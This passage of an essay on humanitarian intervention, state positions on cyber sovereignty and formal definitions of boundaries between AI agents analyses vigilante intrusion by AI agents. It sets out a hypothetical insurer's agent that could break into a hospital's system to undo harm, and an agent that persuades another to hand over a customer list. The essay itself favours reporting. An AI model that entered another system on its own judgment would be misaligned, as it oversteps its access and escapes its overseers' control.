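Kuperman found evidence for this in interviews with the people who started the war in Kosovo. For most of the 1990s the Albanians had resisted peacefully, with their own schools, clinics and taxes. A founder of the LDK, the party that led this resistance, admitted that they had chosen peace because a military option was impossible. The founders of the rebel KLA knew that Serbia would take revenge on civilians. One of them, Emrush Xhemajli, conceded that their attacks would have no military value and described a strategy of winning over the international community. After a victory, leaders may make their plans sound cleverer than they were,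 but a 1993 press report described a similar plan about five years before the rebellion.

Kuperman also cites Harff and Gurr, who found that in at least 30 of 44 genocides or political mass murders between 1943 and 1988, the victims' group had first challenged the state's authority. That does not mean hope of rescue caused the challenges, and most of these cases date from the Cold War, when humanitarian intervention was rarer. Kuperman acknowledges that atrocities can also push people into rebellion.

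His critics point out that the government can make the same calculation as the rebels. In the example above, suppose that the province is also worth 10 to the government, and that its losses from fighting would be 3. With a 20% chance of keeping the province, it can expect 2 − 3 = −1 from a war. It would do better to offer the minority generous autonomy, and the minority should accept any offer worth more than 2. The prospect of rescue should then change the terms of a settlement without causing a war.

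The two sides in Kosovo did not reach such a settlement, perhaps because they had different expectations of NATO. President Clinton announced at the start of the bombing that he did not intend to send ground troops, so Milošević had some reason to think he could outlast the bombing. Kuperman adds that a government may fight a rebellion it expects to lose to discourage other minorities from rebelling. Uncertainty about whether help will come therefore seems more dangerous than the help itself. But after Rwanda, no government could promise rescue and have everyone believe it.

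Another objection is that moral hazard normally depends on hidden behavior, such as where an insurer's customers park, whereas NATO knew what the KLA was doing. After a ceasefire in October 1998, the alliance recorded in its own confidential minutes that the KLA was the main initiator of violence. NATO could have told the rebels that it would not help them if they kept attacking, but it failed to make that threat credible.

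This suggests setting better conditions for rescue rather than ending it. *The Road to Hell?* (Kydd and Straus, 2013) uses a formal model to reach a similar conclusion, that stronger commitments to stop atrocities can reduce them overall if the intervener is relatively neutral and the leaders responsible face other penalties. In the LBJ School's *Why R2P Backfires and How to Fix It*, Kuperman proposes that outsiders acting for humanitarian reasons should do nothing to help rebels unless the government has deliberately attacked civilians. He has never denied that intervention saves lives. His account of Kosovo includes some evidence of deterrence, since Serbian forces held back at first in 1998, apparently to avoid giving NATO a reason to attack.

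### How other states reuse an exception

The case for a strict ban rests more on the risk that others will reuse rescuers' arguments than on what the rescuers themselves do. When Russia annexed Crimea in March 2014, President Putin cited Kosovo as a precedent. He quoted the International Court of Justice, which had advised in 2010 that Kosovo's declaration of independence did not violate international law, and an American submission in that case. When he announced the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, he called it an operation to protect people from genocide and noted that NATO had bombed Belgrade without the Security Council's approval.

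Russia's comparison of its actions in Ukraine to NATO's intervention in Kosovo was poor. There was no massacre in Crimea, and UN monitors had counted 25 civilian deaths on both sides of the front line in eastern Ukraine in all of 2021. No NATO member annexed Kosovo, which came under UN administration, while Russia annexed Crimea within three weeks of seizing it. Russia would probably have found another justification if NATO had never bombed Serbia, but the precedent made Western criticism easier to dismiss as hypocrisy, especially in countries that had opposed the Kosovo war.

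Ukraine asked the International Court of Justice to examine the genocide claim. In less than three weeks the Court said it had seen no evidence to support the claim and ordered Russia to suspend its operations. This was quick for a court, but the war was well under way and Russia ignored the order.

Western governments stretched the exception too. Elden describes how officials in the Bush administration took up the idea of "contingent sovereignty", under which a state forfeits some protection if it fails in its obligations. Richard Haass, then head of policy planning at the State Department, included among these obligations treating citizens humanely, not supporting terrorism and not pursuing weapons of mass destruction. By his definition, a government could support terrorism by failing to control its territory. A 1998 report co-written by Philip Zelikow, who later drafted America's National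 Security Strategy, went further and proposed that suspected states should have to prove they were not secretly developing such weapons. Iraq could not prove this in 2003, and the invaders then found no stockpiles. Within four years, an argument for intervening to stop ethnic cleansing had been extended to suspected weapons programs.

Elden thinks the Bush administration's reasoning resembled Annan's, since both made sovereignty conditional. The main difference was that Annan wanted the Security Council to decide whether a state had failed to meet its obligations, while the administration was willing to decide for itself.

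### Venezuela, January 2026

On January 3, 2026, the United States bombed Caracas and other places in Venezuela, captured President Nicolás Maduro and took him to New York to face criminal charges. President Trump said the United States would "run Venezuela" for at least a while. *Welcome Back to the Rule of Guns and Lawyers* (Rajkovic, 2026) lists shifting justifications for the intervention: drug enforcement, counterterrorism, the restoration of democracy and energy security.

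The criminal charges made the operation look like an arrest. The United States had done something similar in 1989, when it invaded Panama and put its ruler, Manuel Noriega, on trial for drug trafficking. The UN General Assembly condemned that invasion by 75 votes to 20. An American indictment may allow an American court to try someone, but it gives American forces no right to enter another country. The International Court of Justice held in 1949 that a state may not enter foreign waters to collect evidence, so it can hardly be lawful to bomb a capital to seize a defendant.

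Commentators disagree about the part that law played. Upadhayay and Mehrotra (2026), in *Erosion of international law in Trump's threats to global order*, see a new indifference to legal justification and note that Washington largely bypassed the Security Council. Rajkovic argues that the operation was full of legal language, and that this was the problem, because governments now ask whether they can defend an action as lawful instead of whether it is lawful. He traces the habit to Kosovo, when Madeleine Albright, then the American secretary of state, supposedly told critics who said NATO needed the Council's approval to "get new lawyers". The two accounts are partly compatible, because the administration had a legal argument for an American court but did not seek a decision from the Council, the only body that could have authorized force.

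European leaders reacted cautiously. In 2022 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, had described Russia's invasion of Ukraine as a clash between the rule of law and the rule of the gun. In January 2026 she said that the European Union was closely monitoring the situation, supported a peaceful and democratic transition, and expected any solution to respect international law. Many governments had rejected Maduro's claim to have won the 2024 election and did not want to defend him. But they could have defended Venezuela's right to be left alone without defending its government, as the Nicaragua judgment had done for Nicaragua.

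The United States operation in Venezuela broke the rule against force. It also coerced the country over who should govern it, which is close to the center of what non-intervention protects. But it left the territorial integrity norm intact in the narrow sense, because the United States claimed no Venezuelan land and moved no border.

The difference also affects the remedies. Other states can refuse to recognize a seizure of territory even when an American veto stops the Security Council from acting, as the law professor MJ Durkee points out in WashU's *Why international law forbids forcible seizure of territory*. But a state that captures a president gets most of what it wanted almost immediately, and the capture creates no claim to territory that other states could refuse to recognize.

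### Who could cross a boundary to stop an AI system?

Suppose the AI system managing a hospital's appointments starts cancelling urgent operations, and an insurer's agent that exchanges data with it notices. The agent has found a way into the hospital's system and could restore the appointments itself. Whether it should depends on who is allowed to intervene, who can authorize them, and what proof they need.

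Companies are better placed than states here because they usually have a government above them. The insurer can call the hospital, alert a regulator or go to court, so its agent has little excuse for acting alone. These options work less well if the system is in another country, if its owner is a government that wants the harm done, or if the damage happens faster than people can respond.

The standard of proof matters more for AI agents than for states because when developers copy an agent, they copy its exceptions too. Suppose that one in 100,000 encounters involves serious harm, and that agents wrongly see such harm in 1% of the others. Even if they never missed a real emergency, they would break in without good reason about 1,000 times for every genuine rescue. An outsider could also stage an emergency, much as the KLA provoked reprisals, to get a well-meaning agent to break into a competitor's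 system. Reporting is a safer default because a false report wastes someone's time, while a mistaken break-in may itself lead to cancelled operations.

Evidence would be weakest when the harm has not happened yet, as when Gaddafi threatened Benghazi, or if a state wanted to sabotage a rival's AI project because it feared the finished system. The accused party may also hold most of the relevant records, but Iraq is a reason to be wary of making the accused prove its innocence.

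If someone does authorize entry, software can impose tighter limits than the Security Council placed on NATO. A regulator could let a responder pause one process for an hour without letting it read patient files or take over the system. The permission would lapse unless the regulator renewed it. Narrow limits will not always be enough, because pausing the hospital's scheduler might delay other operations, and an owner who is causing the harm deliberately can restart the system.

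An authority also has to be able to act against its most powerful members. Russia could veto Security Council action over Ukraine, and the United States could do the same over Venezuela. The UN Charter already requires a party to a dispute to abstain when the Council votes on a peaceful settlement, but not when it votes on enforcement. A council of AI companies could require members to abstain from every decision about their own systems. It would still need to name and fund a responder in advance, or it could receive a warning like Dallaire's and have no one to send.

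## State positions on cyber operations: boundaries without visible borders

States break into one another's computers far more often than they invade one another's land. A network has no visible border, but its machines have owners and are located in some country, so governments have had to work out whether the old rules about territory protect it. Their answers are the closest precedent for boundaries between AI systems, which run on the same kinds of networks. Governments broadly agree that international law applies online, but they disagree about whether it forbids a state from merely entering a foreign network.

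### Rule or principle

The dispute is over whether sovereignty is a rule or a principle. Kułaga (2024), in *Mapping the Position of States on the Application of Sovereignty in Cyberspace*, borrows this distinction from the British judge Gerald Fitzmaurice, who held that a rule answers the question "what" and a principle answers the question "why". If sovereignty is a rule, an intrusion can break it directly. If it is only a principle, it explains why other rules exist, such as the bans on force and on coercive intervention, and an intrusion that breaks none of those rules is lawful.

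Britain treats sovereignty as only a principle. In 2018 its attorney general, Jeremy Wright, called it fundamental to the international system but said he could not derive a specific ban on cyber operations from it. He said the government's position was that "there is no such rule as a matter of current international law".

Whether a cyber operation breaches international law affects how the victim may respond. A state that suffers a breach may take countermeasures, acts that would otherwise be unlawful, to make the wrongdoer stop. Without a breach, it may take only unfriendly but lawful steps, such as imposing sanctions or expelling diplomats.

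Kułaga collects the arguments for the British view. Almost any contact with a computer changes something on it, so it is unclear where a violation would begin. A strict rule would also turn everyday intrusions into breaches of law, and governments would face public pressure to respond to each one. It would also limit states' own operations in other countries' networks. This last argument probably matters a good deal to Britain, which has an offensive cyber force.

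The reply to the complaint about vagueness is that the ban on coercive intervention is no clearer, since the International Court of Justice has never defined coercion in detail. If only coercive intervention were banned online, a state would also have fewer rights there than on land. In 1949 the Court found that British warships had violated Albania's sovereignty by gathering evidence in its waters, and it did not ask whether they had coerced anyone. None of the Court's sovereignty cases involved hacking, though, so Britain can fairly ask for evidence that states accept the same rule for computers.

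States that accept a rule still have to say what breaks it. Many rely on the non-binding *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, which a group of legal experts published in 2017 at the invitation of a NATO-accredited research center in Estonia. Its criteria are whether an operation caused physical damage or injury, whether it made equipment stop working, and whether it interfered with or took over functions that belong to government, such as elections or tax collection. The *Cyber Law Toolkit*, a public database of national positions, lists Canada, Germany and the Netherlands among the states that have endorsed this approach.

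France sets a much lower threshold. Chatham House, a London research institute, summarizes France's 2019 position as holding that a state's unauthorized intrusion into French systems may itself violate sovereignty. The African Union's common position, adopted in January 2024, is stricter still, treating any unauthorized access by a foreign state as unlawful. Like the newly independent states that backed the ban on conquest, most African Union members are more likely to be victims than offenders.

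### Counting the two sides

By October 2026, 37 states had published their own positions, according to *The future of international law in cyberspace needs more diverse voices* (Khotcholava, 2026). Thailand's foreign ministry had counted 32 a year earlier in *Thailand’s National Position on the Application of International Law in the Cyberspace*. Latvia's cabinet approved another position on December 1, according to its Ministry of Foreign Affairs in *The Cabinet of Ministers approves Latvia’s position* (2026).

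In his survey of state positions as of 2024, Kułaga cites about 20 individual states, plus the 55 members of the African Union, for the view that sovereignty is a rule. Britain firmly rejects the rule, and Australia seems to agree with Britain. Israel declined to take a definitive position. The United States said in 2020 that not every infringement of sovereignty in cyberspace breaks international law. In 2021 it said that some operations below the level of intervention might break international law, but it did not name the rule they would break. Thailand and South Korea have since accepted the rule, judging by CADE's *Three nations outline cyber law views ahead of UN talks* (2025).

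That puts about 75 governments on one side and very few on the other. The majority is less solid than this count suggests, because one document covers all of Africa and most of the world's states have published no position of their own. Still, ComplexDiscovery's *NATO allies converge on the law of cyber operations* reports that 27 of the 32 NATO members are on record, ten of them only through a European Union declaration, and that most also regard sovereignty as a rule.

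But a state can accept the rule and still permit most intrusions. Canada does, and would probably judge many cases the way Britain would.

### One break-in under different tests

Suppose a foreign intelligence agency, working from its own offices, gets into a ministry's network, copies ten thousand files and leaves. It damages nothing, and the ministry's staff don't notice.

| Position | What the test looks for | Copying the files |
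|---|---|---|
| Britain | Coercion | Lawful |
| *Tallinn Manual* | Damage, lost function or interference with government | Probably lawful |
| Canada | Significant harmful effects, with espionage expressly excluded | Lawful |
| France | Unauthorized penetration, judged case by case | Possibly unlawful |
| China | Unauthorized penetration, among other acts | Probably unlawful |
| African Union | Unauthorized access | Unlawful |

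Small changes to the example can reverse some of these answers. The Czech Republic counts an operation as a violation if a foreign state's officers carry it out while physically in the country, even if their target is an international organization. In 2018 Dutch authorities caught four Russian military intelligence officers in The Hague with hacking equipment in the trunk of a car parked next to the headquarters of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. If they had tried the same operation from Moscow, the Czech test would have required proof of a serious effect.

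Whether an operation counts as a violation may also depend on how the victim cleans up. If the ministry finds the intruder, it may have to shut down its network for days. Canada thinks an operation that forces the victim to reboot or reinstall an operating system is probably not a violation, but one that forces it to replace hardware could be. Yet a cautious ministry may replace machines that a more relaxed one would wipe.

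It is also sometimes unclear whose territory an intruder has entered. The Dutch government points out that cloud providers move data between locations that cannot always be traced. Israel asks whether a government keeps a sovereign interest in data it stores on a foreign company's servers abroad. Austria thinks it does, at least for a "data embassy", a facility in another country where a state keeps copies of its records.

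For AI, the most important variation on this case is the theft of a trained model instead of a ministry's files. Norway and Poland hold that sovereignty protects private computers as well as public ones, so it makes little difference that a company owns the model. But copying the model damages nothing and interrupts no service, so under the tests of the *Tallinn Manual* or Canada, a state could probably steal the most valuable thing an AI company owns without violating sovereignty. A non-interference norm that used those tests would protect a data center's cooling system from damage but probably would not protect its models from being copied.

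Tests based on harm can also be eroded in small steps. Canada's position partly addresses this by allowing a series of minor operations to add up to a violation, but the state counting them would need to know that they all came from the same actor.

### Why states put up with spying

Nearly every state able to spy on others does so, and no general treaty forbids peacetime espionage. A government that proposed one would have to stop its own spying or lie about it. Instead, states treat foreign spies as criminals under domestic law, expel a few diplomats and otherwise carry on as before. In 2015 American officials discovered that hackers they believed to be Chinese had taken the personal records of about 21.5 million people from the government's personnel office. James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, expressed some admiration and admitted that the United States would have done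 the same given the chance.

Spying can also help keep the peace. A government that can check a rival's strength is less likely to misjudge it, as Russia misjudged Japan's in 1904. Arms control also depends on such checks, because states use satellites to verify that others are keeping their promises.

A state that insists on this exception must also accept it when the state itself is the victim. *Unclassified intel system hit by hackers, affecting CIA, ODNI* (Starks, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence confirmed a breach of an unclassified system for open-source intelligence. If a foreign government was responsible and only copied data, the United States could call the breach hostile but would have trouble calling it illegal.

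The exception for espionage was easier to defend when spying was slow. An agent with a camera could photograph a few hundred pages in one visit, and risked prison doing it. An intruder on a network can copy a whole archive overnight from abroad.

The intruder could also use the same access to delete the archive. In 2024 American agencies warned that Chinese state hackers had kept access to some infrastructure networks for at least five years. The choice of targets did not look like ordinary espionage, and the agencies concluded that the hackers were preparing to cause disruption in a future crisis. China denied involvement. A law that covers only operations that cause damage would not apply to such access until someone used it.

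### Sovereignty as control at home

China and Russia often use the term sovereignty in cyberspace differently, to mean a state's authority over the internet its own people use. Kułaga cites as examples China's Great Firewall, which blocks foreign websites, and a 2019 Russian law that lets the government cut the country off from the global internet in an emergency. A treaty Russia proposed to the UN in 2023 would recognize each state's right to manage its "information and cultural space" under national law.

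In a single position paper, China seeks both a ban on hacking ministries, which restrains other governments, and control of the domestic internet, which mainly restrains a government's own citizens. It objects to unauthorized penetration of networks, but also to the use of technology to undermine another state's political or social stability, a description that could fit an unwelcome news site. *Всемирный механизм в действии* (2026), in the Russian newspaper *Kommersant*, mentions official fears at the UN that states will use technology to undermine sovereignty, violate territorial integrity and interfere in internal affairs. These terms can refer to malware or journalism, depending on who is using them.

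The contrast with the West is real, but *Sovereignty in Cyberspace from the Viewpoint of International Law* (2025) simplifies it to strict national control versus an open, global internet. *On the Politics and Ideologies of the Sovereignty Discourse in Cyberspace* is more critical of both camps. It describes China, Russia and Iran as "cyber-Westphalia", after the 1648 peace treaties associated with the sovereign state, and the United States and its closest intelligence partners as "cyber imperialism". When the American government promotes openness abroad, it also benefits from being able to reach into so many open networks.

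A non-interference norm for AI could be subject to the same confusion. Persuasion is not intervention when people do it, and there is no obvious reason to treat a machine differently. But a government might agree that nobody should break into its AI systems and still argue that a foreign chatbot interferes in its affairs by answering its citizens' questions about politics.

### Finding out who did it

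Investigators have to connect an intrusion to a machine, the machine to a group of people, and those people to a government. The machine is usually the easiest to find, but it is the least informative because hackers route their work through rented or hijacked computers in other countries. Investigators therefore compare the code, working hours and mistakes with those of earlier attacks, though a clever attacker can imitate another group's code and habits. When malware disrupted the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea, parts of the code pointed to North Korea. Security researchers soon found that someone had planted the resemblance, and in 2020 American prosecutors charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack.

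Linking the group to a government can be harder still. At UN talks in July 2026, states complained that it was getting harder to tell government hackers, criminals and activists apart, according to *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*, a meeting summary from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR). A state is responsible for what private hackers do if it instructs or controls them, but not if it only tolerates them. Similarly, American support for the contras did not make the United States responsible for everything they did.

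Governments may wait before they accuse anyone, since the evidence can reveal how they got it. An attack in October 2019 took down thousands of websites in Georgia, and Georgia and its partners publicly blamed Russia about four months later, which was fairly quick. The European Union took five years to impose sanctions for the 2015 hacking of the German parliament. International law does not oblige the accuser to publish its evidence, as ComplexDiscovery notes, so the accused state can deny everything and other governments must decide whom to trust.

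Slow attribution is tolerable when the response is a sanction, which can still hurt the wrongdoer a year later. It is a problem for countermeasures, because their only lawful purpose is to make the wrongdoer stop, and the operation may be over before the victim knows who was responsible. If AI systems act within seconds, a victim would have to either respond late or act on a guess about who was responsible.

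### Living in each other's networks

Since 2018, US Cyber Command has followed a doctrine called persistent engagement. It assumes that opponents in cyberspace are always in contact, so a military that only defends its own networks will keep losing ground. American units are therefore supposed to watch and disrupt hostile hackers continuously, including inside foreign networks. CEPA, a Washington think tank, reasons similarly, calling cyberspace "a domain of constant contact, where passivity cedes advantage" and complaining that only a handful of NATO members conduct offensive operations.

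During the 2018 congressional elections, for example, Cyber Command reportedly cut off internet access at a company in St. Petersburg that ran fake American accounts on social media. The operation did no permanent damage, but under the African Union's test, getting into the company's systems would still have been unlawful.

Persistent engagement is hard to combine with a rule against entry, so the United States has a strong reason not to accept one. It fits much better with a rule against serious harm. New Zealand accepts sovereignty as a rule but still permits "necessary measures, with minimally destructive effects" against malicious hackers, and Canada reserves a similar right. In repeated-game terms, states have settled into constant intrusion and are trying to limit the damage from it.

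Supporters of the doctrine expect rivals to learn from repeated contact which operations will provoke a response. Perhaps they will, but they could easily misread an operation's purpose. A Russian engineer who finds American code in a power company's network cannot tell whether it was put there to spy, to deter or to cut off the power next week.

The doctrine also affects bystanders. In 2016 Cyber Command attacked Islamic State propaganda on servers in several countries that had no part in the war, after American officials argued over whether to warn those countries' governments. If AI developers adopted persistent engagement, much of the contest between their agents would also take place on third parties' machines.

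### The UN's eleven norms

Governments have discussed the subject at the United Nations since 1998. In 2015 a group of experts from 20 countries, including the United States, Russia and China, agreed on 11 voluntary norms. Three of them tell states what not to do. They should not knowingly let others use their territory for wrongful cyber acts, damage critical infrastructure, or harm the emergency teams that respond to computer incidents. The remaining eight ask states to:

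- cooperate on stability and security;
- consider all the relevant information before blaming anyone for an incident;
- help each other prosecute criminal and terrorist use of technology;
- respect human rights online;
- protect their own critical infrastructure;
- answer requests for help from a state whose infrastructure is under attack;
- keep supply chains secure and limit the spread of malicious tools;
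- report software vulnerabilities responsibly.

None of the 11 norms forbids espionage. Even the norm on critical infrastructure covers only acts that violate a state's obligations under international law, and states disagree about what those obligations are.

*Unpacking the United Nations Open-Ended Working Group on ICT* (Dominioni and Persi Paoli, 2026) traces the most recent round of talks, which were open to every UN member and ran from 2021 to July 2025. States made 3,210 statements over 11 sessions. The final report, adopted by consensus, kept the existing norms, but states still disagreed about how sovereignty and non-intervention apply in practice. Some, including Russia, China, Iran and Cuba, wanted new binding rules, while others, including the European Union, Australia and Japan, thought existing law was enough. An earlier report from the same talks had left open the possibility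 of further binding obligations "if appropriate".

The talks did produce a directory of officials whom governments can contact during an incident. This may be their most useful result, because it lets a government ask whether an intrusion was deliberate before retaliating. In *From Cyberspace to AI*, Lopez Conte (2026) looks to the cyber talks for lessons for military AI, including ways to build confidence. A directory would be one of the easier things to copy, though it would help only if someone answered quickly enough.

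The final report also created a permanent forum, the Global Mechanism, which replaced the temporary groups in 2026. The forum cannot investigate attacks or punish anyone. It held its first substantive meeting in New York from July 20 to 24, under Egriselda López, El Salvador's ambassador to the UN. Delegates described AI as a "force multiplier" that finds vulnerabilities automatically and lets less capable attackers do more. They also argued about who should choose the leaders of the working groups and which outside organizations could attend.

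### How well states comply

Compliance is very poor if the rule is a ban on entry. Even states that endorse strict tests break into foreign networks. Iran's armed forces declared in 2020 that an unlawful intrusion into another state's systems could violate its sovereignty, and Western governments and security firms have since traced many intrusions to Iran. Documents from Canada's intelligence service, leaked in 2014, linked a spying program on Iranian computers to France.

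Even a helpful operation can violate a strict sovereignty rule. In 2019 French police took over the server that controlled a network of infected computers, most of them in Latin America, and used it to make the malware delete itself from about 850,000 machines. They could hardly have asked every owner or government first. France announced the operation in August. In September it published its position on sovereignty, which treats effects that foreign states produce on French territory by digital means as a breach. Few of the computers' owners are likely to have complained, but a French ministry would probably object if Brazilian police removed malware from its computers without permission.

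States have a better record of avoiding serious damage, with large exceptions. In December 2015, five months after the UN experts finished their norms, hackers cut power to more than 200,000 customers in Ukraine. The United States later charged Russian military intelligence officers over this attack and over NotPetya, a 2017 attack that began in Ukraine, spread around the world, and caused about $10 billion in damage by the White House's estimate. Outside wars and long-running conflicts, though, states have seldom used cyber operations to cause damage on that scale. They may be respecting a norm, fearing retaliation, or saving their best access for a war. These explanations are as hard to separate here as they are for conquest, and the evidence is worse because undetected intrusions can't be counted.

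A narrower promise may have had some effect. In September 2015 the United States and China agreed not to steal trade secrets by hacking for the benefit of their companies. The agreement did not cover ordinary espionage. Security firms saw fewer Chinese intrusions into American companies around that time, but one firm dated the start of the decline to 2014, and by 2018 American officials were accusing China of violating the agreement. Its terms were at least clear about what was forbidden, and the threat behind it was credible because Washington had been preparing sanctions.

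### Reading official positions

Since states hide their operations, their published positions are often the only public evidence of how they read the law. In principle, these positions can help create customary law, which depends on what states do and what they believe the law requires. The legal scholar Kubo Mačák, who consulted representatives of almost 50 countries, found that the precise legal weight of such documents remains uncertain. Scottish Legal News' *States urged to clarify legal weight of cyber positions* reports that he advises governments to state what weight they intend their positions to have.

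Positions are most credible where they commit a government to something inconvenient. When Canada says that espionage does not breach sovereignty, it gives up an argument it might want the next time another state spies on it. A general endorsement of international law commits a government to much less. On July 13, 2026, NATO's *Statement of condemnation by the North Atlantic Council* (2026) condemned Russia's "persistent malicious cyber activities" against the alliance's members and partners. Four days later, the Russian foreign ministry declared support for the peaceful use of cyberspace under international law, according to the state news agency RIA Novosti's *Россия выступает за мирное использование киберпространства* (2026).

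Kułaga observes that calling a cyber operation "malicious" has no strict legal consequences, whereas calling it a breach would open the way to countermeasures and set a precedent that might later apply to the accuser.

A government's response to a cyberattack can reveal more about its views than a position paper. Albania is one of the five NATO members that have published no position on cyber operations, individually or through the European Union. In 2022 a cyberattack disrupted its government's online services and destroyed data. Albania blamed Iran and gave Iranian embassy staff 24 hours to leave the country. Iran denied responsibility.

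## Formal definitions: can a boundary be specified for AI agents?

A developer who wants an AI agent to respect boundaries needs a more definite rule than diplomats do, since diplomats can leave a rule vague and argue about each case later. The developer has to write the rule in code or in a model specification, the document that states how the system should behave. One approach defines the boundary by what an agent has permission to use, another by how information gets into and out of a system, and a third by what the law entitles the owner to.

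Suppose two freight companies, Alder and Birch, sell space on ships through a port's booking system. Their agents share the port's database and a limit of 100 computing jobs a minute. Alder's agent deletes Birch's booking records, floods the queue so that Birch's jobs have to wait, persuades Birch's agent to hand over its customer list, and offers lower prices. All four hurt Birch. Most people would condemn the deletion and accept the lower prices, but would want to know more before judging the flooding and the persuasion.

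### What an agent can reach

On an ordinary computer, a program runs with all the powers of the person who started it. Miller and Shapiro point out in *Paradigm Regained* that a game of Solitaire can search its user's email and sell the interesting parts without breaking any of the system's rules. Object-capability security gives each program much less power. A program can act on an object only if it holds a reference that both identifies the object and grants access to it, and the program cannot forge that reference.

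A program starts with the references its creator gives it and gets others in messages. Miller and Shapiro sum this up as "only connectivity begets connectivity". If the port's booking service holds a reference to Birch's records, it can send that reference to Birch's agent. Alder's agent can't get a reference to them unless somebody who already has access passes one on.

A reference can also give limited access. *Robust Composition* (Miller, 2006) describes a small program that sits between an agent and a resource, forwarding some requests and blocking others. The port could use one to let Alder's agent read and change only Alder's bookings, so that it couldn't delete Birch's records. But if the port carelessly gives both agents access to the whole database, the deletion breaks no rule, because under this definition whoever hands out the references sets the boundary.

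Flooding is harder to prevent because Alder's agent needs access to the queue and is allowed to send each job. Miller distinguishes corruption from denial of service. A program he calls defensively consistent never gives a well-behaved client a wrong answer, but other clients may keep it from answering at all. He considered it infeasible to guarantee service between machines on the open internet. He thought consistency was often enough because an attacker tends to gain more from corrupting data than from stopping the service, and because people notice when a service stops. On its own system, the port can limit flooding by attaching a quota to each reference.

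The persuasion gets past these controls too. Miller and Shapiro distinguish permission, which is what a program may do directly, from authority, which includes what it can get other programs to do. Alder's agent never has permission to read Birch's customer list, but it has authority over the list as soon as Birch's agent is willing to send a copy. An engineer therefore has to know how Birch's agent behaves to work out what Alder's agent can bring about, and nobody can fully predict a language model's behavior.

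*AgentCap* (2026) proposes a partial remedy. An ordinary AI agent both chooses an action and, in effect, authorizes it, so an attacker who can influence its choice can use its permissions. AgentCap puts a gate outside the model, which checks whether the agent holds a capability for that action. Suspicious requests lower the agent's trust score, and if the score falls low enough, the agent can lose its capabilities. Birch could use such a gate to stop its agent from exporting the whole list. But if the agent's job includes sharing some customer details with partners, the gate has to let some details through, and the model still chooses which ones to send.

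### What passes around the boundary

Permissions exist only where someone has set them up. The AI researcher Andrew Critch wanted a definition that would also cover cells, people and countries. In *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, he defines a living system as a part of the world with an interior and a boundary that roughly separates it from everything else. The interior and boundary together make decisions that maintain this arrangement.

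The definition builds on an idea from statistics called a Markov blanket. For example, an office's only contact with the world might be a mail slot, with a clerk who records every letter in and out. The clerk's log is a Markov blanket because someone who has read it would learn nothing more about the office by watching the street, or about the street by watching the office.

Critch divides the state of the world at each time *t* into four parts:

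- *V*ₜ, the interior, which he calls the viscera;
- *A*ₜ, the active boundary, through which the system acts;
- *P*ₜ, the passive boundary, through which it perceives;
- *E*ₜ, the environment.

Influence from outside should reach the interior through *P*, and influence from inside should leave through *A*. He measures departures from this pattern with conditional mutual information. Mut(*X*; *Y* | *Z*) is the amount, in bits, that *Y* reveals about *X* to someone who already knows *Z*. The two kinds of leak are

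Infil(φ) = Agg Mut((*V*ₜ₊₁, *A*ₜ₊₁); *E*ₜ | *V*ₜ, *A*ₜ, *P*ₜ)

Exfil(φ) = Agg Mut((*P*ₜ₊₁, *E*ₜ₊₁); *V*ₜ | *A*ₜ, *P*ₜ, *E*ₜ).

Here φ is a probability distribution over possible histories of the world, and Agg combines the leaks at all times *t*, for instance by averaging them. Infiltration is the information the environment gives about the system's next state beyond what the system's present state and perceptions already give. Exfiltration is the same measure in the other direction. The boundary is perfect if both are zero.

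Suppose Birch's records are part of its interior, and Alder's agent flips a coin to decide whether to delete them. Nothing inside Birch reveals how the coin landed, so information from the environment adds one bit to a prediction of whether the records will survive, which counts as one bit of infiltration for that moment. The persuasion adds none, because Alder's message arrives through Birch's perceptions and the list leaves through Birch's actions. Lower prices add none either. The flooding counts if the port's computers run Birch's agent, since a crowded queue then stalls the agent directly. If Birch runs the agent on its own servers and only waits for results from the port, the flooding doesn't count, because the agent only perceives the delay.

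The formula assumes that the world has already been divided into parts. If an analyst counted the shared database as part of the environment, they would find no infiltration when Alder deleted the records. Someone still has to decide whose records they are, which is much of what a definition was supposed to settle.

Information is also a poor measure of damage. If Alder's agent deletes the records with 99% probability, the infiltration falls from 1 bit to about 0.08. If the deletion is certain, it falls to zero, because there is no uncertainty left about what the agent will do. A causal definition would avoid this by comparing what happened with what would have happened if Alder's agent had acted differently, but someone would have to choose which alternatives to consider.

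The measure also doesn't identify what caused the infiltration. *E* includes Alder's agent, every other agent and the power supply, so a high number could result from an attack or a faulty disk. Critch's variables describe the world in full detail, so no one could use them to calculate infiltration for a real system. An auditor would have to use a much simpler model, and the result would depend on what that model left out.

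Abram Demski, another AI researcher, raised a more basic doubt in *Agent Boundaries Aren't Markov Blankets*, crediting the argument to Sam Eisenstat. If an agent may go left or right depending on what it sees, no fixed set of places forms its boundary. A blanket around the left-hand path is empty when the agent goes right, and one around both paths encloses things that aren't the agent. This problem arises in practice because operators move AI agents between servers in response to prices and load. John Wentworth replied that a blanket can be any variable that makes the inside and the outside independent of each other once its value is known. Demski took this to allow variables such as the temperature of the skin, wherever the skin happens to be, and conceded that the argument had relied on an unnecessary assumption. He still thought that using such variables might lose the causal structure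 that separates inputs from outputs.

In a conversation quoted in *Criticism of Markov blankets as «boundaries» from Abram Demski*, Demski said he would like a mathematical definition of "trying not to violate another agent's boundary". He knew of no framework that supplied one but saw no fundamental reason why one couldn't exist. The post's author later withdrew the criticism of Markov blankets because Demski had changed his mind about them. A norm would still need the definition he asked for, because a norm governs what agents try to do, and infiltration measures only what happened to them.

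Critch also suspects that groups of living systems tend to develop ways of respecting boundaries, because very different minds could agree on concepts like information and causation. He calls this speculation but thinks there is a theorem to be found. The hawk-dove model is a reason for caution, because it has two stable conventions and in one of them the owner always gives way.

### What the owner is entitled to

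Property law is older than either approach and influenced at least one of them. Miller's account of why programs should keep their data private drew partly on the economist Friedrich Hayek, who saw property rights as a way to keep people's plans from conflicting. A driver who knows that nobody else may take the truck tomorrow can plan deliveries without asking what everyone else intends to do. Birch's records are similarly valuable to it because its plans depend on them.

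Owners can consent to give up some of their rights. In *Gaming the Future*, an updated version of a book she wrote with Miller and Christine Peterson, Duettmann (2024) calls an action voluntary if it depends only on the player's own internal logic. People tend to agree only to what they expect to benefit them, so she argues that, as a rule of thumb, voluntary dealings move the world toward outcomes that make someone better off and nobody worse off. Alder's lower prices are an exception, because Alder and its customers deal voluntarily and both gain, but Birch loses. The law normally allows this because Birch has a right to its records but not to its customers.

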